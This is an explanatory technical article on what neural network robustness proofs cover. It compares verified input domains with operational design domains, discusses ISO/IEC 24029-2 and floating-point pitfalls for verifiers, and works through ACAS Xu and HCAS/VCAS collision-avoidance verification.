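# Where a neural network robustness proof applies: verified input domains and operational design domains

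## What a robustness proof says about its inputs

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science in which researchers try to prove mathematically how neural networks behave. A neural network is a program whose numerical settings are learned from example data rather than set by a programmer. Engineers use neural networks to detect pedestrians in camera images, for instance, or to steer one aircraft clear of another. A small change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can completely change a trained network's output. A network is robust if its output stays the same, or within stated limits, when its input changes within stated limits.

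*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite test set can certify a network across its complete input space, so testing alone cannot establish robustness. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but only those specified in its claim. Car and aircraft makers use everyday terms, such as daylight, road type or top speed, to describe the conditions under which their systems may operate. Whether a proof applies to a vehicle on a particular road depends on how well the inputs in its claim match these operating conditions, and they often match poorly.

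### The form of the claim

A neural network turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers, so it is a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. The inputs are pixel brightnesses for a camera network, and distances, angles and speeds for a collision avoidance network. The network alternates multiplications and additions with a simple non-linear step. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

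A verified claim about f has this form:

**for every x in D, P(x, f(x)) holds.**

A robustness proof shows that a network f satisfies a property P for every input x in a set D, called the verified domain. ISO/IEC 24029-2 has its own wording for D. P is a condition on the output f(x), but it also depends on x because the acceptable output often depends on the input. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write the claim as an implication that if x meets the condition on inputs, then f(x) meets the condition on outputs.

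A counterexample is an input in D whose output violates P. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small example in which the function adds 1 to its input, D is all x up to 0.1, and P requires an output of at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the claim is false.

In practice D is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input variable. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for using boxes: they can express many practical safety properties, and current verifiers process them efficiently. The shape of D is therefore chosen partly to suit the verifiers, and the inputs of interest may not fill a box.

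### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a domain and a property, and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) labels these outcomes "true", "false" and "unknown". It defines a verifier as sound if every claim the verifier labels "true" is true, and as complete if the verifier returns "true" for every true claim. An incomplete verifier leaves some questions open, which is less serious than the false assurance an unsound one can give.

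Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and a network with two ReLUs shows why. Let h(x) = 0.5 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and suppose we want to prove that the output stays above 0 for every x in [0, 2]. This is true, since the lowest output is 0.5, at x = 0. Suppose the verifier tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each term. Over [0, 2], max(0, x) lies between 0 and 2, and max(0, x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can prove only that the output is at least 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines the lowest value of one term with the highest value of the other, and no single x produces both. *FAME* (2026) describes this outcome, in which the verifier cannot prove a true property, as a "don't know" state.

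The usual remedy is branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a divide-and-conquer strategy that splits the problem and runs the same approximate check on each part. Here, D can be split at x = 1. On [0, 1], the term max(0, x − 1) is 0, so h is at least 0.5. On [1, 2], max(0, x) is at least 1 and max(0, x − 1) is at most 1, so h is again at least 0.5. Together, the two proofs show that h is at least 0.5 on all of D.

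Real networks may need many such splits, and the verifier may run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest for these tools. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Verifiers also have bugs, like other software. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect result and earns 10 for a correct one.

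Even a sound verifier usually proves its claim about f in exact arithmetic, but the computer in a vehicle rounds its results. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision, a common number format, and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but badly on particular hardware or software, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Their result shows that the gap between proven and actual behavior can be arbitrarily large, but because they designed the networks to deceive verifiers, it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in networks trained without that aim.

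### Small regions and whole operating ranges

Two claims of the same logical form can cover input domains of very different sizes. A local claim covers a small region around one reference input x\*, the domain D = {x : ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε}, where ε is a small number and the bars measure distance. If distance means the largest change in any one pixel value, D is a box in which every pixel may get lighter or darker by at most ε. The property is typically that the network gives every image in D the same label as x\*.

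One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One of these networks labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. With ε at 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the images as correctly labelled throughout their regions and reached its 1,000-second limit on 6.58%. This result consists of 6,604 separate local theorems, one for each certified image. Unless a new photograph is nearly identical to one of those images, it lies outside all of their regions and no theorem applies to it, however high the percentage.

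The regions can be very small. MetaRoom, another benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include, involves recognising indoor objects when a robot's camera moves. Its description gives the examples of a 0.01 mm shift and a 0.00025 degree turn, which a working robot's camera can hardly avoid exceeding.

At the other extreme, the benchmark cersyve requires a property to hold at every point of a bounded state space. Its networks certify the safety of control systems with two to six state variables, and D is defined by the lower and upper limits of each variable. Many claims fall in between. In Albarghouthi's account, one property of the aircraft collision avoidance networks called ACAS Xu covers all situations in which the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the own aircraft is fast. That domain is not centred on a sample point, but it covers only part of the operating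 range. Jin and colleagues observe that manual specifications typically leave large parts of the input space unverified, so adding more such claims by hand does not necessarily close the gaps.

A robustness claim can cover the whole range of normal operation only if someone can define that range. An engineer can write down the limits when the inputs are five or six physical quantities, but nobody knows how to do this for images. Most combinations of pixels are noise, as Albarghouthi notes, and no one cares which label a network gives them. A useful claim would cover the operational inputs, those that the network receives in service, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that in most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition. The common workaround is to approximate the set by small regions around the training inputs, so local claims about images are, in effect, a substitute for a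 claim about the whole set.

### Declared conditions and network inputs

Road vehicle engineers start instead with the world outside the sensor. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the definition and notes that these conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a fixed area, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. For level 5 automation, the highest level, the ODD has no limits, according to the ISO scope text in iTeh Standards' *Road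 Vehicles*. Guidance from the University of York requires a vehicle with a declared ODD to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state.

In aviation, the operational domain (OD) describes the operating conditions of the aircraft or the whole system, while the operational design domain (ODD) applies to the learned component inside it (*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, 2026). The ODD refines the OD. It also defines the neural network's input space, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

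An ODD declares conditions such as "daylight", but a verifier must be given numbers, and sensors turn one condition into countless different inputs. There are therefore four sets to distinguish: the conditions declared in the ODD, the inputs that those conditions can produce through the sensors, the verified domain D, and the inputs that the training data cover.

In this example, the makers of the daylight vehicle above trained a pedestrian detector on camera frames from one summer, including a few from after dark. A verifier has proved the detector robust within small boxes around some of the daylight frames. The detector also receives one number for the headlight switch, 0 for off and 1 for on. The table gives an example input for each pair of sets. An input counts as "in the ODD" if the conditions that produced it are in the ODD.

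| Pair of sets | Example input | In | Not in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD and sensor inputs | A noon frame taken at 30 mph, identical to one taken at 20 mph | Inputs the ODD can produce | ODD |
| ODD and D | A noon frame after fresh snow | ODD | D |
| ODD and training data | A summer frame from after dark | Training data | ODD |
| Sensor inputs and D | A verified frame with the headlight value at 0.5 | D | Inputs the ODD can produce |
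| Sensor inputs and training data | A January frame with low sun in the lens | Inputs the ODD can produce | Training data |
| D and training data | A verified frame with every pixel one step lighter | D | Training data |

The 30 mph frame illustrates a problem with enforcing the operational design domain by inspecting network inputs. A single image does not reliably show whether the vehicle is within the speed limit, so the vehicle has to check its speed by other means.

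The headlight value of 0.5 comes from a practice that Cordeiro and colleagues describe. Specification writers commonly let a variable that should be exactly 0 or 1 take any value in between, because enforcing the exact values requires much more computation as the number of such variables grows. A proof over the larger set is still valid for the real switch positions. However, a counterexample at 0.5 refutes the claim as written, even though no switch will ever send that value.

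The January frame is probably the most worrying of the six, because the makers have declared that the vehicle works in daylight but the network was not trained on this kind of daylight. Researchers have tried to measure such gaps. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a metric by de Gelder and colleagues for how much of an ODD a set of recorded driving scenarios covers. The objectives of EASA, the European aviation regulator, include showing this kind of coverage. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates "in-ODD" inputs, which are consistent with the component's defined input space, from "in-distribution" inputs, which are consistent with its intended function as the training process treated it. According to that paper, the surrounding system has to ensure that the component receives only inputs that are both.

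Occasionally, a network's training data are the same as the full set of inputs it has to get right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concerns collision avoidance networks that replace a lookup table, which stores the correct output for each state on a grid. These networks are trained on the entire table, and the states in it are the only inputs they have to get right. No camera network is trained on every image it has to get right.

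### Outside the domain

The claim applies only to inputs in D, so the network's output for an input outside D neither supports nor refutes it. Showing that the claim is false requires an input in D that produces a bad output.

Two very small networks make the difference concrete:

f(x) = 1 − 5·max(0, x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − 0.1·max(0, x − 1)

Let D be the interval [0, 1] and let P require an output above 0. For any x in D, x − 1 is zero or negative, so max(0, x − 1) is 0 and the output is exactly 1. The same argument proves P for both f and g because they are identical on D.

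The outputs of f and g differ once x exceeds 1. The output of f reaches 0 when 5·(x − 1) = 1, so the property fails from x = 1.2. The output of g reaches 0 when 0.1·(x − 1) = 1, so the property fails from x = 11. At x = 2, f outputs −4 and g outputs 0.9. The proof over [0, 1] does not show whether a network fails just past the boundary or much further out; that takes a separate measurement or a proof over a larger domain. Over [0, 2], a sound and complete verifier would return a proof for g and a counterexample for f.

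The edge of D therefore has to be exact. The claim that f stays above 0 on [0, 1.19] is true, since f(1.19) = 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.02 on the input, x = 1.21, where the output is −0.05, would count as a counterexample to this true claim. Earlier editions of the verification competition permitted a small tolerance on the constraints. In 2026 the organisers began checking the input of every submitted counterexample against the original limits with no tolerance, because relaxing those limits changes the problem the verifier had to solve.

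## How ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines the input domain

The form "for every x in D" leaves open how an engineer decides what belongs in D. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard, addresses that choice. It is part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the 23-page text for developers who assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software or hardware meets a specification. Neural network verifiers use these techniques.

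The committee defines a domain as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". An attribute is any property of an object that a person or a machine can distinguish, by measuring it or by judging what kind it is. Sentence length is an attribute, and so is the weather in a street scene. The definition therefore combines two of the sets that the previous section kept apart. The domain consists of network inputs, but it is described in terms of the world outside the sensor. The developer has to translate one into the other.

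In ISO/IEC 24029-2, a proxy specification is a mathematical condition on the input that stands in for a change in the environment, such as different lighting. In one of the standard's examples, the network must give the label "car" to every image made by rotating a photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees. These images stand in for what a tilted camera would record. A proof covers only the rotated images, so the developer needs other evidence that a tilted camera produces similar ones.

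### Face capture as limits on pixels

The committee illustrates its definition with a system that captures faces. The face must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of it to be visible. The system works best with the camera at face height and performs worse when the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. It can still detect half-profile faces, though less accurately, if most facial features are visible.

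None of these conditions directly limits pixel values. Face size is the number of pixels a face occupies, and a face of any given size can be light or dark and appear anywhere in the frame. In practice, another program would have to find the face, measure it and reject the small ones before the network received them.

A developer can write the visibility condition as pixel limits, but only around a known photograph. Suppose the face fills a square of 40 by 40 pixels, or 1,600 in all. If more than 70% must be visible, fewer than 480 pixels may be hidden, so a patch of 21 by 21, which hides 441, is allowed. If every pixel in the patch can take any value from 0 to 255 and all the others keep their values in the photograph, the possible images form a box. This box contains the photograph with any object covering that patch. The patch fits into the square in 400 positions, so 400 boxes cover every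 square obstruction of that size or smaller. They don't cover a scarf 40 pixels wide and 11 high, which hides 440 pixels but doesn't fit into any of the patches. A second photograph would need another 400 boxes.

Camera angle is much harder, because many pixels change together when a camera moves. If a bright spot slides from left to right across a two-pixel image, the possible images are (1 − t, t) for t between 0 and 1, so the two values always add up to 1. The smallest box that contains these images lets each pixel range from 0 to 1 independently, so it also includes (0, 0), an image with no spot, and (1, 1), an image with two. A detector that correctly reports nothing at (0, 0) would violate the property "reports a spot" over this box, even if it were right about every image that can occur.

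It is better to limit t itself and use a formula to generate the image from it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows this because it describes attributes as a way to generate new members of the domain from existing ones. The formula is simple for the 5-degree rotation, which mostly moves pixels already in the photograph. A view from 30 degrees higher shows parts of the head that are not in the photograph, so the developer would need a three-dimensional model of the head, and the proof would apply to images generated from that model.

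The face-capture example also mixes conditions on inputs with expectations about performance. "Detectable at a lower level of accuracy" belongs in the property P, not in the domain D. Saying that performance degrades beyond 30 degrees does not set a boundary for D, so the developer has to decide whether a view from 35 degrees is outside the domain or inside it with a weaker property.

### What the standard requires of a domain

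In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Clause 5.2, on the notion of domain, contains one requirement, that clearly defined attributes determine the domain. It recommends that the domain specification be sufficient for the system to do its task, and that the training data represent the data the network will receive in use. It also recommends limits on the attributes in the robustness specification. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft had weaker wording on attributes, saying that a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes if it is "to be of practical use". Representative training data remained a recommendation, so a developer can meet the requirement in 5.2 with a precisely described domain that the training data barely cover.

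The next clauses describe four kinds of property. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is the extent to which it varies. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, which can show, for instance, whether a network recognises a vehicle by its wheels. Reachability concerns a network that acts repeatedly on its surroundings, such as one that steers an aircraft. A reachability claim covers a set of starting states, and the developer must also supply a model of how each action affects the next state.

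To verify a network's stability, the developer must state the domain, the output values and the expected property. The result must hold across the whole domain, not just on the training or validation data. The committee also requires developers who compare two networks to use the same domain for both. A network certified on 66% of its test images for pixel changes of up to 2/255 is therefore not comparable with one certified on 80% for changes of up to 1/255.

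A developer can ask whether a network is stable for a fixed threshold or ask for the largest stable domain. In the second case, D is the answer instead of being chosen in advance. For the small networks f and g in the previous section, with "output above 0" as the property, the largest domains extend from 0 to just under 1.2 for f and just under 11 for g. These limits come entirely from the networks, so someone still has to find out whether the inputs in service stay below them.

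### Finite sets and boxes of real numbers

ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects. Its example is the set of 8-bit colour images with n pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values with 256 levels each, so there are at most 256³ⁿ images. For 32 by 32 pixel images, this number has 7,399 digits. That is too many to check one by one, but the set is finite and therefore bounded.

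Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, a domain is bounded only if it contains finitely many points. The boxes that most verifiers use do not meet this definition, because even a box with one input variable ranging from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many real numbers. Mathematicians would call that interval bounded because it has a lower and an upper limit.

The mismatch in terminology does not rule out boxes. Clause 5.2 requires the domain to contain bounded *objects*, meaning objects with a finite number of attributes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 attributes, one for each value, even if each value can be any real number between its limits. In the committee's terms, a box of real-valued images is an unbounded domain of bounded objects.

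A proof over such a box also covers the 8-bit images inside it, just as a proof over every headlight value from 0 to 1 covers the two actual switch positions, 0 and 1.

This reasoning assumes that the deployed network computes the same function as the network in the proof, which is usually false because the computer rounds the results of its calculations.

### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

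Szász and colleagues use the term "deployed network" for a network that runs in a particular environment. The environment includes the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware, the software libraries and the order of operations. The order can change the result of a sum because floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step.

In single precision, the result of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ depends on the order of the operations. Working from left to right gives 4, and every intermediate result is exact. Starting with 2²⁴, adding the 1s one at a time and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, because rounding removes each added 1, as in the previous section's example.

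Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so Szász and colleagues treat the output of a deployed network as the set of all results that its environment can produce. A claim about the deployed network must hold for every result in this set, at every input in D that the number format can represent.

Well-designed verifiers allow for rounding, but only to keep the exact answer within their bounds. A verifier that adds the six numbers from left to right obtains a lower and an upper limit of 4, which is correct for the exact sum but excludes the 0 that some machines will return. A verifier that starts with 2²⁴ has to round the upper limit up at each step and obtains the range from 0 to 8, which includes both answers. Szász and colleagues prove that if an environment permits every order of addition, the verifier's interval always misses a possible output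 for some order and some input. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding the orders that give the extreme results is computationally intractable in general.

The researchers built sums of this kind into a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each sum worked as a switch, and its result determined whether the network behaved normally or misclassified almost everything. Accuracy on the test images was 98.11% in the normal state and 0.11% in the other. The researchers ran the networks with order-dependent switches in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed at once). On a graphics processor running PyTorch, a widely used library, changing only the batch size from one to ten raised one network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

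They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks, using the first 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the easiest of the three order-dependent switches, and four detected the second. None detected the hardest, which is a sum like the example above but with 512 ones. None detected the switch that responds to the number format either. The paper attributes the four successes to luck, since those methods offer no guarantee.

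Ordinary testing would catch some of these failures. If the number-format switch had been triggered, a developer who reran the test images on the target machine would see accuracy fall to almost nothing. The same test would have missed the hardest order-dependent switch, which stayed in its normal state in all eight environments.

Rounding also makes the outputs of networks without a planted switch differ between machines, which matters most where a proof has little margin. If the deployed output differs from the exact output by at most δ throughout D, a proof that the exact output is greater than δ guarantees that the deployed output is above 0. But a reliable δ is hard to find, and it depends on the environment. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves this, but they note that if the order of operations is fixed, a verifier can use the same order, precision and rounding, so that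 its bounds hold for the running network. Such a proof applies to one network in one environment, and a new software library or processor may invalidate it. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

### Deployment, coverage and changes in service

Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 follows the network through its life cycle and includes a subclause on deployment (7.4). The standard is a paid document, however, and its public sample ends in clause 6, so only the headings of clause 7 are public. They include "Covering parts of the input domain" (7.3.2), "Robustness on a domain of operation" (7.5.2) and "Changes in robustness" (7.5.3). These headings are not enough to establish what the subclauses require.

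The draft of part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) gives some indication of what part 2 says about deployment. Part 3 covers statistical methods and follows the same stages as part 2. It requires developers who assess a move to new hardware or software to consider both the change of arithmetic and the reordering of numerical expressions, and it refers to subclause 7.4 of part 2 for details. The committee therefore evidently knew in 2023 of these two effects, which Szász and colleagues exploited. Whether subclause 7.4 requires a new proof after deployment is not public.

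For the verification and validation stage, which includes 7.3.2, the draft requires test data to cover the domain of use "as much as possible". Developers may divide the domain into regions if they justify the division, and they must compare the robustness in each region with a threshold set beforehand. The heading of 7.3.2 could plausibly refer to a formal version of this process, which would prove the property region by region.

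In operation, the aim is to check that the domain where the system is used is still compatible with the one on which developers validated it. The draft requires developers to regularly collect representative data and test the network on it against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. When they re-evaluate the system, they must document how both the network and the domain have changed.

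The draft counts some changes as out-of-domain that would not affect a proof. It describes a speech recognition system intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers. If 80% of the speakers are male, measured performance may change, and the draft treats this as a robustness concern even though every speaker belongs to the intended population. A proof over a set D covers every input in D regardless of how often it occurs, so the proof still holds when the proportions change. If Austrian speakers start using a system built for the German of Germany, however, the inputs themselves change, and a proof over the original domain may not cover the new ones.

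Statistical methods can explore a much larger part of the input space than a verifier can, and they can find counterexamples, but they do not guarantee that none remain. Under the draft, a network counts as robust if its performance drop, failure rate or estimated probability of failure stays below the chosen threshold. It may therefore pass with known failures inside the domain, which would make a proof of robustness over that domain impossible.

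Part 3 is not yet a published standard. ISO/IEC registered the draft on 2 December 2025, and Greece's standards body invited public comments from 2 February to 27 March 2026. The draft reached the "close of voting" stage on 28 April 2026.

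## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the whole operating range

Some networks have so few inputs that engineers can write down limits for all of them. The best-known examples are the networks in ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. ACAS Xu is part of the ACAS X family, which is intended to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. Because the ACAS Xu networks replace a lookup table, engineers can compare their outputs with the table's at every state on its grid.

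### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the own aircraft's nose
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading
- v_own, the speed of the own aircraft
- v_int, the speed of the intruder
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

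*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can keep its course. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" for 3 degrees per second. Pagetti (2023) defines the system's operational design domain as "pre-defined ranges of inputs", so here that domain and the network use the same variables.

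The table stores a score for each advisory in each grid state. Designers calculate the scores from a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends on the current state, the action taken and chance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation for two simplified systems. They set every score Q(s, a) to zero and then repeatedly apply this update:

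Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, with penalties for near midair collisions, alerts, and reversals of an earlier advisory. T is the probability that the next state will be s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum picks the best action in each of them. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. After enough updates, Q scores each advisory with its consequences included, and the system issues the one with the best score.

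The table is large because its size is the product of the number of grid values for each variable. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe a grid with 41 distances, 39 values for each of two angles, 12 for each of two speeds and 10 for τ. That makes 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 89,799,840 states, and there are five such tables, one for each previous advisory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* puts the memory needed at 4 GiB or more, while the latest version of one widely available flight management computer has 512 MB.

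Networks take up much less space than the table. Katz and colleagues studied an array of 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and each has 300 ReLUs and takes the other five variables as inputs. But a network only approximates the table, so it can give a different advisory at a grid state. It also produces outputs between grid states, where the table has no entries. Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous network.

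### The ten properties of 2017

Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex for these networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. It starts with a trial solution that may violate some ReLU constraints, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs keep failing. This avoids trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

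The researchers wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks to which it applied.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 (low is good) | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 proofs |
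| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 proofs |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 proof |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 proof |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 counterexample |
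| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 proof |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 proof |

The researchers decided that the behaviour in the counterexamples to property 2 was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The property required something the system didn't need. In the counterexamples to property 8, the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

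Property 9 shows how little of the range one claim may cover. It applies to the network for τ = 5 seconds and a previous advisory of "weak right", within these limits:

- 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000 feet
- −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14 radians, which is 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the nose
- −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01 radians, so the aircraft fly in almost exactly opposite directions
- 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150 feet per second
- 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 feet per second

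The widest limits in the ten properties are 0 to 60,760 feet for distance, a full circle for each angle, and speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the own aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Property 9 covers 8.2% of these distances, 4.1% of the directions, 0.16% of the relative headings, 4.5% of the own speeds and 12.5% of the intruder speeds. Multiplied together, these shares come to about one part in 32 million of a single network's range. Volume is a crude measure, since a nearby head-on encounter matters more than most others, but almost all of the range is outside the proof.

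Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, counted grid states in a smaller open-source table, which has 860,672 states for each combination of τ and previous advisory. Property 9 contains 60 of these states: five distances, two directions, one heading, two own speeds and three intruder speeds. Most of the other properties fall outside the table. Property 1, for example, requires an own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, but the table's maximum is 200.

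Only property 7 uses the widest limits for all five variables, and it was one of the cases where Reluplex ran out of time. Jia and Rinard report that a verifier from 2020 still took 1.7 hours to analyse it. A proof of property 7 would show only that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, not that its advisories are correct.

### Making the table the requirement

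The table allows a much stronger property, which requires the network to give the same advisory as the table in every state. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 early networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn.

An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness. If 95% of states need no manoeuvre, a network that is right in 98% of those and 60% of the others still scores 96.1%. In the lower figure, "weak left" in place of "strong left" counts as a disagreement, just as a turn in the wrong direction does, so the figure does not measure the rate of dangerous errors. Part of the gap may come from changes to the table. Julian and Kochenderfer note that the networks learned an early version of it, and Boniol and colleagues use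 a grid with ten values of τ instead of the networks' nine.

Boniol and colleagues propose storing each table as a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the input in which identical parts appear only once. It can be compact because large regions of the table have the same advisory. The diagram for the table used after "strong right" has 483,638 nodes for nearly 90 million states, and it gives exactly the table's advisory for every state.

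Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but added part of the table to correct them. This hybrid design works in four steps:

1. Engineers divide the input range into boxes with edges at the table's grid values.
2. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory that the network can give inside the box is consistent with the table.
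3. If the verifier can't confirm this, the engineers copy the table's entries for that box into a separate store, called the safety net.
4. In flight, the system looks in the store first. If the current input lies in a stored box, the system uses the table's entry, and otherwise it runs the network.

If an incomplete verifier returns no answer for a box where the network is correct, the only effect here is that the engineers store a few entries they didn't need.

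Suppose the only input is distance, and the table gives "turn" at 0 and 1 miles and "clear" at 2 and 3 miles. The network gives "turn" up to 1.5 miles and "clear" beyond that, except for a mistaken "turn" between 2.4 and 2.6 miles. The network agrees with the table at all four grid values. But in the box from 2 to 3 miles, both table entries are "clear" and the network can give "turn", so the check fails and the box goes into the store. An aircraft at 2.5 miles then gets "clear" from the table. The table's entries at 1 and 2 miles differ, so agreement in that box can't mean that one advisory is correct throughout. Presumably it means that the network may give either.

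The proof covered one slice of the operating range. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Damour and colleagues fixed τ at 0 seconds, the own speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. They divided the space of the remaining variables, ρ, θ and ψ, into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, on the boxes, then ran two slower verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, on those it left undecided. The networks in the two best configurations agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the stored entries took up 162 kB and 39 kB, respectively.

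The same paper describes the combined system as agreeing with the table "across the entire operational domain". The method would provide this agreement if someone ran it everywhere. Boniol and colleagues' grid has 1,440 combinations of τ and the two speeds, and a proof for one combination does not cover the others. A proof for all speeds would also need boxes that extend from one speed value to the next. Each speed has 12 values, and so 11 intervals, which would turn the 304,000 boxes into almost 37 million for τ = 0 alone. Each box would also be harder to verify because the speeds would vary inside it.

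*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) develops a certification argument from the hybrid design. The table is the specification, so a system that always agrees with it meets its requirements by definition. The paper bases this argument on a draft aviation standard and presents it as the authors' own interpretation of that draft.

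### Checking every grid state in HCAS and VCAS

In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center applied a different version of the design to the complete grids for HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer created these simplified open-source systems because parts of the ACAS X family were not publicly available.

An HCAS network takes three inputs, and its grid has 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 relative headings. A VCAS network takes four inputs: relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, and the time to closest approach. The researchers could run each network on every grid state and store the table's advisory wherever the network was wrong, so they didn't need a verifier.

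| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of states the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

From these averages, the store holds about 7,500 of HCAS's 2.15 million states and about 813,000 of VCAS's 36.5 million. A less accurate network would need a larger store, but the system would still be correct. The researchers also tested the networks on the data used to train them, which is valid here because the networks never receive any other inputs.

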